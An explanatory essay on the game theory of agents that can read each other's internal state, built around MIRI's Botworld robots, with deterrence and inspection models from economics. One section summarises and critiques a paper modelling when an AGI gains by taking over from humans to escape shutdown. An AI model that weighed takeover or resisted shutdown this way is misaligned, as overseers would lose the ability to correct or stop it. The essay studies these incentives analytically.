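# Incentives for attack and surveillance among agents that can read each other's internal state

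## Robots that can inspect and destroy each other

Botworld, released in 2014, is a simulated grid world inhabited by robots, each running a program held in its own memory. In the simplest encounter, two robots stand in the same square and each must decide what to do. It can use the Inspect command to get a copy of the other's memory, including its program, or the Destroy command to remove the other from the game and leave its parts and possessions on the ground. It can also walk away, or stay and do nothing.

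The question belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Players usually have to guess each other's intentions. Here, a robot can read another robot's internal state, meaning its program and the current contents of its memory. In a world without chance, that comes close to reading its intentions. But a robot can't attack or escape during a step it uses to inspect another.

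### Why the world exists

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote Botworld as new recruits at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. In its announcement, MIRI traced the project to a gap in the standard models of an intelligent agent, which split the universe into an agent and an environment that interact only through input and output channels. Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for a program that learns from rewards, have this form, and so does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner with unlimited computing power. Such an agent's model of the world does not include the agent itself. For example, MIRI said, it could not understand how its surroundings might heat its memory chips and cause errors in its calculations.

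A later introduction to the problem, *Embedded Agency* (2019), compares the standard model to a man called Alexei playing a video game. He observes and affects the game only through the screen and controller, and no monster in it can read his mind or kill him. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the same comparison for AIXI, whose policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. Players like these never face a choice between reading a rival and destroying it.

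Researchers have made several attempts to move the agent inside its world. In the most drastic one that Wyeth and Hutter review, a model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They think better of a version of AIXI from MIRI that can reason about machines as powerful as itself, though it too needs unlimited computation.

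Botworld is more modest than either, since it provides an environment for agents but no theory of how an agent should think. A robot's memory is a basic object in that environment. Usually nothing outside disturbs it, but other robots can read or wipe it. MIRI pointed out that someone who can read an agent's memory can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what the simulation does, so how the agent decides matters as well as what it decides.

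Many readers asked Soares what they were supposed to do with Botworld. He replied in *Exploring Botworld*, a post that accompanied version 1.1, that it was meant for putting a given kind of agent into small awkward situations to find out where it goes wrong. He was not trying to start programming competitions, and he had no plans to make Botworld into more than "an explanatory tool". The new version came with four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, a Self-destruction game and the Precommitment game, in which a robot has to rewrite its own program in a form that another robot can check. None of the four covers the simple case of two robots that can inspect and destroy each other, and nobody appears to have published a solution to that case, so it has to be worked out from the rules.

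### What a robot is, and what the others can see

The rules are at least exact. Soares (2014), in *Illiterate Botworld*, set out the source code of version 1.0 without its commentary, and version 1.1 reorganised the code while leaving the workings alone. A robot has four components:

- a frame, with a colour and a strength that limits how much weight the robot can carry;
- an inventory of the items it carries;
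- a processor, whose speed is the number of instructions the robot may execute in each step of the game;
- a memory, which is a list of registers, each with a size limit. The first holds the program, the second the robot's input and the third its next command.

At the end of every step, each robot receives an input that lists the robots in its square, what each of them did, and any loose items there. The list shows each robot's frame and inventory, so a robot can count its neighbours' shields, but it doesn't show their processors or memories. To learn those, a robot must inspect its target. A successful Inspect adds the target's processor speed, number of registers and memory contents to the inspector's input only.

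The act of inspecting, however, is public. The list of actions identifies the inspector and the target and includes failed attempts, so every robot that remains in the square knows who inspected whom, but not what the inspector found. Only a robot that leaves doesn't see the list, because its input describes the square it has entered. It therefore never learns whether anyone tried to attack it as it left.

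An inspector also needs somewhere to put what it reads. If an input is too large for the input register, the code trims it from the end, and the copied memory comes last. A robot with a small input register can therefore receive all the public news and lose part or all of the secret that it spent a step to get. (This follows from the order in which the code packs the input. Soares does not present it as a feature.)

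### What happens in one step

In Botworld, a robot gives one command per step. It can move to a neighbouring square, lift or drop an item, inspect, destroy or build a robot, or pass. Inspecting a robot therefore uses up the whole turn, whereas in Core War, an older game in which programs fight inside shared memory, reading an opponent is an ordinary machine instruction.

All commands in a square resolve at once. Every robot's command is already in its output register when the step begins, and the code reads all of them before it resolves any, so no robot can react to the others until the next step.

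Soares counts each Inspect or Destroy as one attack on the target. Shields are items that protect against attacks, and the code compares *a*, the number of attacks on a robot in a step, with *s*, the number of shields it carried when the step began.

- If *a* ≤ *s*, every attack fails.
- If *a* > *s*, every attack succeeds.

In both cases, each attack uses up one shield while any remain. A robot with one shield gets no benefit from it against two attackers, because both attacks go through and the shield is still used up. A robot with three shields against the same two attackers stops both in the first step, has one shield left, and succumbs to both in the second. In general, *a* attackers who attack at every step break through *s* shields in step ⌊*s*/*a*⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. A single attacker needs *s* + 1 steps.

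Because Inspect and Destroy count equally against shields, shields protect a robot from inspection as well as destruction. An inspector must wear the shields down, and its failed attempts leave the target with less protection against the next Destroy. One robot's Inspect can also help another robot's Destroy succeed. If the target has one shield, a single Destroy fails, but a Destroy that coincides with another robot's Inspect succeeds.

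A robot that moves into an open neighbouring square escapes any Inspect or Destroy directed at it in that step and keeps all its shields, however many robots attacked it. A robot that tries to move into a wall stays where it is and remains a target. A robot entering a new square is also safe from attackers there, but only in the step in which it arrives, because they chose their targets from the robots already in the square.

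A robot's command still takes effect if the robot is destroyed in the same step. Two unshielded robots that attack each other in the same step are therefore both destroyed, and a robot destroyed while building another still leaves the new robot behind. An inspect command also completes, but the destroyed robot never runs its program again, so it can't use what it read. To avoid retaliation, an attacker must strike at least one step before the other robot does, or while the other robot is doing something harmless.

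A destroyed robot leaves behind its frame, its processor, its registers and whatever it was carrying. The registers are blank, so a robot that wants to know a rival's program has to read it before destroying the rival. The attacker does not own these items until it picks them up, which it must do one at a time in later steps, each within the limits of its frame's strength. If two robots reach for the same item, neither gets it. Instead of picking up the parts, the attacker can build a new robot from one frame, one processor and any number of registers, and fill its memory as it likes. A destroyed enemy's parts can therefore become an ally in the very next step.

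### A meeting, step by step

Suppose robots A and B share a square and carry no shields. In the first step, A inspects B and B passes. The inspection reveals B's processor speed and memory to A, and B's input shows that A has inspected it. Both robots then run their programs to choose a command for the second step.

At this point A can in principle compute exactly what B will do in the second step before choosing its own command. B's next command depends on its program, the rest of its memory, its speed and its new input. A has a copy of the first three and can reconstruct the input. B received the same public list as A, apart from its own place in the list, and the private part of B's input is empty because B inspected nobody. Chance plays no part, since Botworld's machine has only four instructions, which blank a register, join the contents of two registers, split the contents of one, and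 copy a register if another is empty. This is a deduction from the code, not a result that Soares claims. A would also need a processor fast enough to run B's whole program inside its own within one step's allowance of instructions, and an input register big enough to have taken the full copy.

If B had chosen Destroy in the first step, A would be gone and B untouched. If B had moved, A would have learned only that B had left. If B had inspected A at the same moment, each would hold a copy of the other, and A's forecast of B would have to include B's forecast of A. This last case is mutual visibility, which is much more complex than one-sided visibility, where only one agent can read the other.

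### What a player is trying to get

Whether A should want to destroy B depends on how the game is scored. Each player in Botworld supplies a robot's initial program and has a home square. A player's score is the total value of the items carried by robots in that square when the game ends, regardless of whose robots they are. Items on the ground do not count. Each game sets its own values for items.

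A robot is thus valuable only for what it brings home. Destroying a rival earns no points in itself, but a player may do it to take the rival's cargo or parts, or to stop it from attacking. A player might even benefit from sacrificing a robot if that robot's last command completes a better robot.

A visiting robot's cargo counts for the host, so a player can make a gift by sending its robot into the other player's home square. Soares used this to build the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Exploring Botworld*. Each of the two players has a home square containing one robot, which carries an item worth 1 to its own player and 2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either stays or moves into the opposite square. The following table shows the scores calculated from that description, with the left player's score first in each cell.

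| | Right robot stays | Right robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot stays** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Left robot moves** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both robots stay, each player has its own item at home, worth 1. If only the right robot moves, the left player's square has both items, worth 1 + 2 = 3 to that player, and the right player's square is empty. If both move, each player gets the item it values at 2.

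The numbers in the cells are payoffs, which measure everything a player cares about in the outcome. A player who minded being exploited would therefore have different payoffs. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If the other robot stays, the left player gets 1 by staying and 0 by moving. If the other robot moves, the left player gets 3 by staying and 2 by moving. Staying is the best reply in both cases. A choice that is best whatever the other player does is called a dominant strategy, and a player that has one doesn't need to predict the other's choice.

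A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both robots to stay, which gives each player 1. Both players would prefer that both robots move, which would give each 2, but either player could then gain by switching to stay. An equilibrium is a prediction about where self-interested players may settle, not a recommendation.

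Reading the other robot's program would clearly be useful in this game, but the rules prevent it because the robots start in different squares and each robot's single command is already in its register before the first step. If they start in the same square, have time to inspect each other, and can use Destroy, the game becomes the two-robot cell, which is the opening encounter with numbers added.

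Like many games, the Stag Hunt in *Exploring Botworld* has no dominant strategy. Each of the two players' robots has just enough time to attack one target, collect one item and return home. They can attack either of two unshielded hare robots, which each carry one low-value item, or a stag robot, which has one shield and carries two high-value items. The shield blocks a single attack on the stag, but two attacks in the same step succeed, and each hunter takes home a high-value item. Without the time limit, a lone hunter could use up the shield with its first attack and succeed with its second.

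Soares gives no values, so suppose that a hare's item is worth 1, that each of the stag's items is worth 4, and that players who both hunt hares go after different ones. If one player hunts the stag, the other does best by joining in, which yields 4 instead of 1. If one player hunts a hare, the other does best by also hunting a hare, which yields 1 instead of 0. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Both players are better off in the first, but the payoffs don't determine which one they will reach, since a player who doubts that the other will hunt the stag has good reason to settle for a hare.

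So far each player has picked a single action, which is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and its payoff is the resulting average. Mixing doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A robot that moves half the time averages 0.5 against one that stays and 2.5 against one that moves, and in both cases it would get more by always staying. In the Stag Hunt, mixing produces a third equilibrium, in which each player hunts the stag with probability 1/4. Hunting the stag then earns 1/4 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as hunting a hare, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

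Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies at all. John Nash proved that there is then always one in mixed strategies, a result that *A multiplayer game model to detect insiders in wireless sensor networks* states along with the difficulty just met, that a game with several equilibria leaves open which one to choose. (The theorem needs a finite number of players and actions, which any Botworld game of fixed length has.)

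In Botworld, however, a mixed strategy can fail because a robot's machine cannot generate random numbers. The player has to randomize beforehand, either by choosing at random which program to load or by storing random digits in a register. Other robots cannot predict the result, which is normally the point of a mixed strategy, but a robot that successfully Inspects this one can read the result in its memory.

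## Working out when attack pays

### The two-robot cell

Two robots without shields share a square. Neither inspects the other, so each must choose between staying, destroying and leaving without knowing what the other will do. In the two-robot cell, a robot that leaves gets 10, which represents whatever it can earn elsewhere. If one robot stays and the other destroys it, the attacker gets 20 and the victim gets 0. If each destroys the other, both get 0.

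Most of this follows from Botworld's rules. The 20 stands for loot that the attacker still has to carry home. (Few robots could carry the victim's frame, which weighs 100 in the code that Soares published, while a shield, a processor or a register weighs 1.) But the rules give the robots no reason to stay together, so the cell adds a reason. Two robots that stay peacefully each get 15 in the low-gain version and 22 in the high-gain version, as if they had a job that needs both of them. A robot whose companion leaves has nobody to work with or rob, and gets 10. The numbers are illustrative, and the solutions below are calculated from them, not taken from published results.

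| | Other stays | Other destroys | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot stays** | 15, 15 (low-gain) or 22, 22 (high-gain) | 0, 20 | 10, 10 |
| **Robot destroys** | 20, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| **Robot leaves** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

In the low-gain version, peace is not an equilibrium, because either robot could get 20 instead of 15 by attacking. Neither a successful attack nor mutual destruction is an equilibrium, because a destroyed robot would have done better to leave. In every pure equilibrium, either both robots leave, or one leaves while the other chooses Destroy and hits nothing. Each robot gets 10 either way. In mixed equilibria, at least one robot still leaves for certain and both still get 10.

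The threat of attack therefore leaves each robot worse off by 5, the difference between 15 and 10, even though no robot is destroyed. Someone who judged the danger by counting destroyed robots would find none, and might conclude that the Destroy command made no difference.

In the high-gain version, an attacker would get 20 instead of 22, so staying in peace is an equilibrium. The equilibria in which a robot leaves also remain, so a robot has to judge which equilibrium it is in. If the other robot attacks with probability *q* and otherwise stays, staying is worth 22(1 − *q*) and leaving is worth 10. Leaving is better when *q* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%.

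Destroy never beats Stay in this version. It earns 20 instead of 22 against a robot that stays, and the two commands do equally well against a robot that attacks or leaves. A frightened robot therefore has a reason to leave but no reason to attack. In the low-gain version, Stay never beats Destroy, so the choice is between attacking and leaving. Attacking is better as long as *q* is below 1/2.

### The general test

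To apply the same reasoning to another world, one needs four payoffs from its rules: *P* for peace, *F* for striking alone, *M* for mutual attack and *S* for being struck. If the other agent attacks with probability *q* and otherwise stays, attacking brings *qM* + (1 − *q*)*F* on average, while staying brings *qS* + (1 − *q*)*P*. Attack pays when

*q*(*M* − *S*) > (1 − *q*)(*P* − *F*).

This inequality contains two motives for attack. The predatory motive, *F* − *P*, is the gain from attacking an agent that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive, *M* − *S*, is the gain from attacking, rather than staying peaceful, when the other agent attacks at the same moment. The distinction comes from *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, a 2008 working paper by the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel that was published in a journal in 2010.

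If the predatory motive is positive, an agent will attack even a rival it trusts completely. If the predatory motive is negative and the pre-emptive motive is positive, the agent attacks only when *q* is above (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *F* + *M* − *S*). This test compares attacking only with staying, so if the agent can also leave, attacking must be better than leaving too.

Under Botworld's simultaneous rule, a robot under attack dies in that step whether or not it has chosen Destroy. *M* therefore equals *S*, the left side of the inequality is zero, and predation is the only remaining motive for attack. The predatory motive is 5 in the low-gain version and −2 in the high-gain version, so peace fails in the low-gain version and can hold in the high-gain one.

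A small change to the rules would undo this. Suppose the world resolved commands one at a time in random order, so that whichever robot went first would survive. *M* would then be the average of 20 and 0, which is 10, while *S* stayed at 0. In the high-gain version, attacking would be better than staying as soon as *q* exceeded 2/12, or 1/6, even though the payoffs for peace and for a lone strike are the same as before.

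### Striking a step early

A robot in Botworld can pre-empt a rival, but only by striking in an earlier step. Suppose two high-gain robots must stay together for two steps to get 22 each, and that the rival will do nothing in step 1 but will strike in step 2 with probability *p*. A robot gets 20 for certain if it strikes in step 1, and 22(1 − *p*) on average if it waits. Striking is better when 20 > 22(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is greater than 1/11.

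The general test applies here with one change: *M* is replaced by 20, because an attacker that moves first gets 20 even from a rival that was going to attack. This raises the pre-emptive motive from 0 to 20. A robot that would need to be 55% sure of an attack before it ran away needs to be only 9% sure before it shoots, provided it can shoot first. The option to leave doesn't prevent this, because leaving is worth only 10.

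The rival might also strike in step 1, with probability *r*. Striking in step 1 is then worth 20(1 − *r*) and waiting is worth 22(1 − *r* − *p*), so striking is better than waiting when *p*/(1 − *r*) exceeds 1/11. The threshold is the same, but it now applies to the chance that the rival will strike in step 2 if it hasn't struck in step 1. The risk that the rival strikes in step 1 can't be a reason to strike in step 1, because that strike kills the robot whether it strikes or waits. It can be a reason to leave, which is better than striking once *r* is above 1/2.

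The longer peace has to last, the smaller the risk per step needed to justify an immediate attack. If peace has to last ten more steps instead of one, and the rival may strike in each with probability *p*, waiting is worth 22(1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a risk of just under 1% per step is enough.

A high-gain robot gains nothing from Destroy at the last step, so if each robot knew for certain that the other was of this kind, both could wait. Pre-emption therefore requires some doubt about the rival, and *p* comes from that doubt. The rival may have a fault in its program, or it may value peace at 15 instead of 22.

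### How a little fear spreads

Doubt can also reinforce itself, as Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 in his classic account of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his model, either side may attack by mistake after a false alarm. This possibility gives each side slightly more reason to strike first, and knowing that the other side has the same reason strengthens its own.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) worked out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* when such a spiral ends with both sides building weapons. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Building costs a country *c*, which only it knows. A country that doesn't build when the other does loses *d*, which is more than any possible *c*, and a country that builds alone makes a small gain *µ*, before subtracting *c*. In the general test's terms, *P* = 0, *F* = *µ* − *c*, *M* = −*c* and *S* = −*d*. A country builds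 if its cost is below *qd* + (1 − *q*)*µ*, where *q* is the chance that the other builds.

As an example of the spiral, suppose *d* is 10, *µ* is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A country with a cost below 0.1 builds whatever the other does, and the chance of facing one is 1.25%. That is enough to make countries with costs up to 0.22 build as well, which raises the chance of facing a builder to 2.8%. Countries with costs up to 0.38 then build too, and so on. After ten rounds almost half of all possible countries build, and after fourteen they all do. Nearly 99% of them would have most preferred that neither side build.

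Baliga and Sjöström proved that peace is impossible, however small *µ* is, if for every *c* the share of countries with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. An even spread meets this condition. The spiral can stop if countries with low costs are rare enough. For example, if 1.25% had costs below 0.1 but almost none had costs between 0.1 and 1, no more countries would join in the first round. The spiral therefore depends on having enough slightly nervous countries to link the few aggressive ones to everybody else.

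The spiral also relies on *M* being greater than *S*, which means a country that expects the other to build is better off building too. This isn't true within a single step of Botworld, because fear makes robots leave, and robots that leave don't threaten anyone.

Even with two steps, the spiral is hard to start. Suppose 5% of robots strike in step 2 whatever happens, 10% value peace at 21 and the rest value it at 22. Those that value it at 21 will strike in step 1, because waiting is worth at most 21 × 0.95 = 19.95. The others now face more danger, but the extra danger comes in step 1, when they can't forestall it. They stay, because striking in step 1 would get them an average of 20 × 0.9 = 18, while staying gets them 22 × 0.85 = 18.7. The fear spreads only once here because, under Botworld's rules, both robots die if they strike each other at the same time.

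Two of the remedies that Baliga and Sjöström examined are relevant to robots that might learn about each other. If everyone knows just one country's cost, the spiral cannot start. With the numbers above, whenever that cost is at least 0.22, as it is in 97% of cases, there is an equilibrium in which that country doesn't build and the other builds only if its own cost is below 0.1.

The other remedy is talk, even though nobody is obliged to tell the truth. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which countries with fairly low costs of building weapons announce that they are hawks, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive both claim to be doves. If both countries say they are hawks, neither builds. If one says hawk and the other dove, both build. If both say dove, neither builds unless one is lying. Fairly tough countries are willing to sound hostile because they most want to match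 the other side's choice, and the announcements settle what that choice will be. As the most aggressive countries become rarer, the chance of peace approaches certainty. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk can't solve Schelling's original problem, which is caused by a faulty alarm.

### Why more weapons can help or harm

Fear and greed are separate motives, so anything that reduces one may increase the other. Chassang and Padro i Miquel used this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles seem to fuel civil wars in Africa.

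In their model, two groups choose in each period between peace and attack, and the first attack ends the game with payoffs that represent the war that follows. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever *P*, which now stands for all the future benefits of peace, is at least *F*. The payoffs *M* and *S* don't matter, because nobody expects an attack. More weapons make any war more destructive, which reduces *F*, so in this case they always make peace easier to sustain.

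The result changes if each group sees the value of peace with a small private error, because neither can then be sure what the other will do. For groups of equal strength, peace now lasts only if *P* − *F* is greater than *M* − *S*, even when the errors are almost zero. This condition means that a group would rather stay peaceful if it thought the other was as likely to attack as not. More weapons still reduce *F*, but they also reduce *S*, the payoff to a victim caught by surprise, and may reduce *S* faster than they reduce *M*.

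The following table shows how this can play out. It uses invented payoffs, with peace worth 22 throughout.

| Weapons | *F* | *M* | *S* | *P* − *F* | *M* − *S* | Attack pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 10 | 8.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Medium | 18 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Heavy | 5 | −40 | −45 | 17 | 5 | 77% |

Predation becomes less attractive as weapons get heavier, but medium weapons make suffering a surprise attack so much worse that peace fails the test. With heavy weapons, even the side that strikes first does badly, and peace is safe again. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a different model, based on bargaining, and also finds that the risk of conflict can first rise and then fall as the losses from conflict grow.

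Chassang and Padro i Miquel drew two more conclusions that go against the usual logic of deterrence. Unequal strength increases the stronger side's temptation to attack, but it can still help peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side would gain little by striking first. Promising that peacekeepers will arrive late weakens deterrence by making war less harmful, but it may help overall because it also makes being caught by surprise less harmful. Their model leaves out bargaining, which is central to James Fearon's explanation of war.

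### Shields and third robots

Botworld has only one weapon, and it always kills a robot that has no shield, so only protection varies. If each robot in the low-gain version has one shield and the robots spend several steps together, a lone attack fails and uses up the target's shield. The list of actions shows the target who attacked it. The target then leaves, and the attacker ends up with 10 instead of the 15 it would have had under peace. One shield each is therefore enough to make peace an equilibrium.

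If only one robot has a shield, the shield can give that robot a reason to attack. Suppose that in the high-gain version robot A has a shield and robot B has none. If both attack in the same step, B dies and A survives with 20. If B attacks while A stays, A loses its shield but can still leave in the next step for 10. A's pre-emptive motive within a single step is therefore 20 − 10 = 10. Setting aside later dangers, A should attack once the chance that B attacks exceeds 1/6, whereas without the shield it would have no reason to attack.

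A third robot changes the calculation again, because a target with *s* shields falls immediately to *s* + 1 attackers. Two hunters bring down the stag this way in the Stag Hunt from *Exploring Botworld*. The stag does nothing, however, and a robot in its position might respond.

Suppose three robots, each with one shield, share a low-gain square. Peace is worth 15 to every robot that still has a companion at the end, and two attackers can split loot worth 20. If A and B destroy C, each gets 15 + 10 = 25. They still have their shields unless C hit one of them, so they have little to fear from each other afterwards. So although any two robots could live together safely, adding a third gives any two a reason to attack the other one. With two shields each, all three would be safe from a joint attack in any single step. If C expects the attack, it will leave and get 10, so again there may be an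 incentive to attack without any robot being destroyed.

C's best hope may be that one of its attackers thinks ahead. In 2006, the economist James Jordan studied this kind of reasoning in what he called pillage games, where any coalition can rob a weaker one without losing anything. Suppose each player's strength equals its wealth, and one player has half of all the wealth while two others have a quarter each. The rich player could rob either of the poorer ones, but the other would be its next target and so has a reason to defend the first. Together the two are exactly as strong as the rich player, so it can't rob them.

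This defence fails if the bystander doesn't realize that it is next. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker that strikes one victim while a bystander decides whether to help. Only the attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each. If the bystander knew that it was also a target, it would help, and the victim would fight. If it thinks the attacker is only after the victim, it stays out, and the victim surrenders because fighting alone would be worse.

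The bystander compares two quantities. One is the probability that it is next, given that the first attack was worth its cost *c*. The other is κ, its expected loss from joining the fight as a share of the loss from being conquered. It may stay out if the probability is no higher than κ. When every permitted pair of gains between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with the first victim always the more valuable, the probability works out as (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). Let κ be 0.5. If attacking costs 0.2, the probability is 67% and the bystander joins. If attacking costs 0.5, it is only 33%, and the attacker can take its victims one at a time. As Che and colleagues point out, a higher cost of attack discourages aggression but also makes any attack that does happen look like a special case. (Joint resistance may remain a second equilibrium.)

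In Botworld the bystander also needs time to respond, because it sees an attack only after the step is over, when an unshielded victim is already scrap. If the victim has enough shields to survive the first step, the bystander can still choose a side.

There may also be unnoticed bystanders, because a robot's input doesn't show who is in the neighbouring squares, and another robot could arrive from one of them at any moment. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asked how far an argument for attack still holds when an agent doesn't know who else is around. Ten of the sixteen treatments of the decision that he examined assume a known set of players.

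In one of Dam's examples, an agent faces a known aggressor over a first step and two later ones. If nobody else is present, the agent can expect to live 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If unseen parties may be present, striking is sure to remain better only if the agent thinks the probability that one of them will act, by attacking it, helping it or striking the aggressor, is at most 44.5%. With six later steps the limit falls to 39.8%, and with two hundred it falls to 3.9%. These limits allow for the beliefs about strangers that are least favourable to striking, such as that they will help an agent that holds back and attack one that strikes. An agent with ordinary evidence about its neighbours could be justified in attacking even when the probability is well above the limit. Dam's result shows only that facts about the target alone can't settle whether to attack.

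### A table for humans and an AGI

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies a similar table to humans and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The AGI earns a reward *r* in each step, and humans may shut it down in any step with probability *p*. It can cooperate, or it can take over at a one-time cost *C* and never face shutdown again. It values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before, where γ is a number below 1. Cooperating forever is worth *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and taking over at once is worth −*C* + γ*r*/(1 − γ). The difference between the two, Δ, is the AGI's incentive for confrontation.

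With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so the AGI gains from takeover if *C* is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov then models a game in which the humans either trust the AGI or pre-empt it, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. He concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists unless Δ is negative.

The highest cost at which takeover is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt means shutdown and the attempt itself has no cost, takeover is worth attempting only if its probability of success is at least 50.25/99, or about 51%. The cost threshold depends just as much on the fixed risk of shutdown. If humans shut down a cooperative AGI with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, the threshold falls from 48.75 to about 8.

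At *p* = 0, Δ equals −*C* − *r*, which is negative for every γ. The AGI in this model earns the same *r* after a takeover as before, so it wants control only to avoid shutdown. This makes the step from the formula to the game doubtful, because Saklakov describes trust as letting the AGI continue without intervening but calculates the AGI's reply to trust with the risk of shutdown still included. If trust meant no shutdown, cooperation would always be the AGI's best reply to it.

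Saklakov makes a smaller error in saying that trust and cooperation are not an equilibrium at Δ = 0. They are an equilibrium, because the AGI gains nothing by switching to fight and the humans lose by switching to pre-emption.

When Δ is above 0, peace is not a pure equilibrium, but whether both sides always fight depends on the AGI's payoff when both attack. Saklakov describes this payoff (*M*) only as "low", and sets the AGI's payoff at 0 if the humans pre-empt while it cooperates (*S*). If *M* is above 0, the AGI always fights and the humans always pre-empt. If *M* is below 0, an AGI that expects pre-emption would rather accept shutdown than fight, humans who expect it not to fight would rather trust it, and an AGI that they trust would rather fight. No pair of fixed choices is then stable. In the only equilibrium, each side randomizes between its two options, so peace has some chance.

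## Working out when it pays to look first

So far, each robot has had to guess what the other would do. Inspecting the other robot first lets it find out, which can stop it from attacking a harmless robot as a precaution. But inspection uses resources, and a rival that expects to be inspected may change its behaviour.

### The price of a look

In Botworld, looking takes a whole step, and it is useless against a rival that strikes at once. But the robot would have been just as exposed if it had stayed or struck, so the danger counts against looking only if the robot would otherwise have left.

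A rival's shield delays a look by one step, just as it delays a strike. If two high-gain robots need to stay together for two steps, and one has a shield and may strike in the second step, the other can neither read it nor kill it in time. The other robot can only wait or leave, and waiting is better unless the chance of an attack is above 6/11.

Because Soares's rules make inspections public, the rival can also react to one.

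### Looking before shooting

In the two-step high-gain case without shields, the rival can strike only in step 2 and does so with probability *p*. A robot that can't look strikes first if *p* is above 1/11.

Suppose now that it can inspect in step 1, and that the copy tells it for certain what the rival will do. If the rival is peaceful, the robot stays and gets 22. If the rival is hostile, the robot leaves in step 2 and gets 10, since striking in that step would kill both. On average, looking is worth

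22(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 22 − 12*p*.

| Chance that the rival strikes in step 2 | Wait | Look | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.9 | 21.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 19.8 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 15% | 18.7 | 20.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 19.6 | 20 |

Looking beats waiting by 10*p*, and it beats striking as long as *p* is below 1/6. Without the option to look, a robot whose suspicion is between 9% and 17% would shoot first. With Inspect available, it shoots nobody, so a peaceful rival survives.

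Inspecting may also lose the robot *k* points through missed work. Looking first is then the best choice only if *p* lies between *k*/10 and (2 − *k*)/12. If *k* is 0.5, for example, the range runs from 5% to 12.5%. The range disappears at *k* = 10/11, so a look is never worth more than about 0.91 points in this case. It is worth most when *p* is 1/11, where waiting and striking are equally good. A more trusting robot would probably be safe without looking, and a much more suspicious one would prefer to strike.

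Looking could also provoke the rival, if its program treats an Inspect as the start of an attack. Let *p*′ be the chance that an inspected rival strikes in step 2. Looking is then worth 22 − 12*p*′, which is still better than waiting if *p*′ is less than 11/6 of *p*. So looking can nearly double the chance of a strike and still be the better choice, because the robot that looked knows when to leave.

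An extra step makes a bigger difference. Suppose the robots must stay together for three steps and the rival can strike only in the third. A robot that looks in step 1 and finds a hostile program can now strike in step 2 and get 20 instead of 10. Looking is worth 22 − 2*p*, which is more than 20 for every *p* below 1, so the robot has no reason to shoot before looking, however suspicious it is.

The longer case, in which the rival may strike in any of the ten steps after the first, falls between these two. When the robot could not look first, a risk of just under 1% per step justified an immediate attack. If it can look first and learn when the rival will strike, the risk has to be about 8% per step to justify one.

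### When the rival expects to be watched

So far we have treated the rival's probability *p* as fixed. But a rival that knows it may be inspected will take that into account when choosing how often to attack, and the inspector will choose how often to look.

We use the low-gain version, where peace is worth 15, and give only one robot a weapon. The other robot, the watcher, can inspect the armed robot before any attack, which lowers the watcher's payoff by *c*. The watcher can trust the armed robot and stay, inspect it and leave if it finds an ambush, or leave at once. The armed robot chooses between peace and an ambush, and for now we assume it can't tell whether the watcher has inspected it.

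No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the armed robot were always peaceful, the watcher would save *c* by not looking, but if the watcher never looked, the armed robot would ambush it. In a mixed equilibrium, each robot randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its choices.

- If the armed robot plans an ambush with probability *a*, trusting is worth 15(1 − *a*) to the watcher, and inspecting is worth 15(1 − *a*) + 10*a* − *c*. The two are equal when *a* = *c*/10.
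- If the watcher inspects with probability *i* and otherwise trusts, peace is worth 15 to the armed robot. An ambush is worth 10 if the watcher looks and 20 if it doesn't, or 20 − 10*i* on average. The two are equal when *i* = 1/2.

If *c* is 1, the armed robot plans an ambush 10% of the time, and half of these ambushes succeed. The watcher gets 13.5 on average and the armed robot gets 15. If *c* falls to 0.1, the armed robot plans an ambush only 1% of the time and the watcher gets 14.85, but the watcher still inspects half the time. The watcher's average payoff is 15 − 1.5*c*, so it prefers to leave if *c* is above 10/3.

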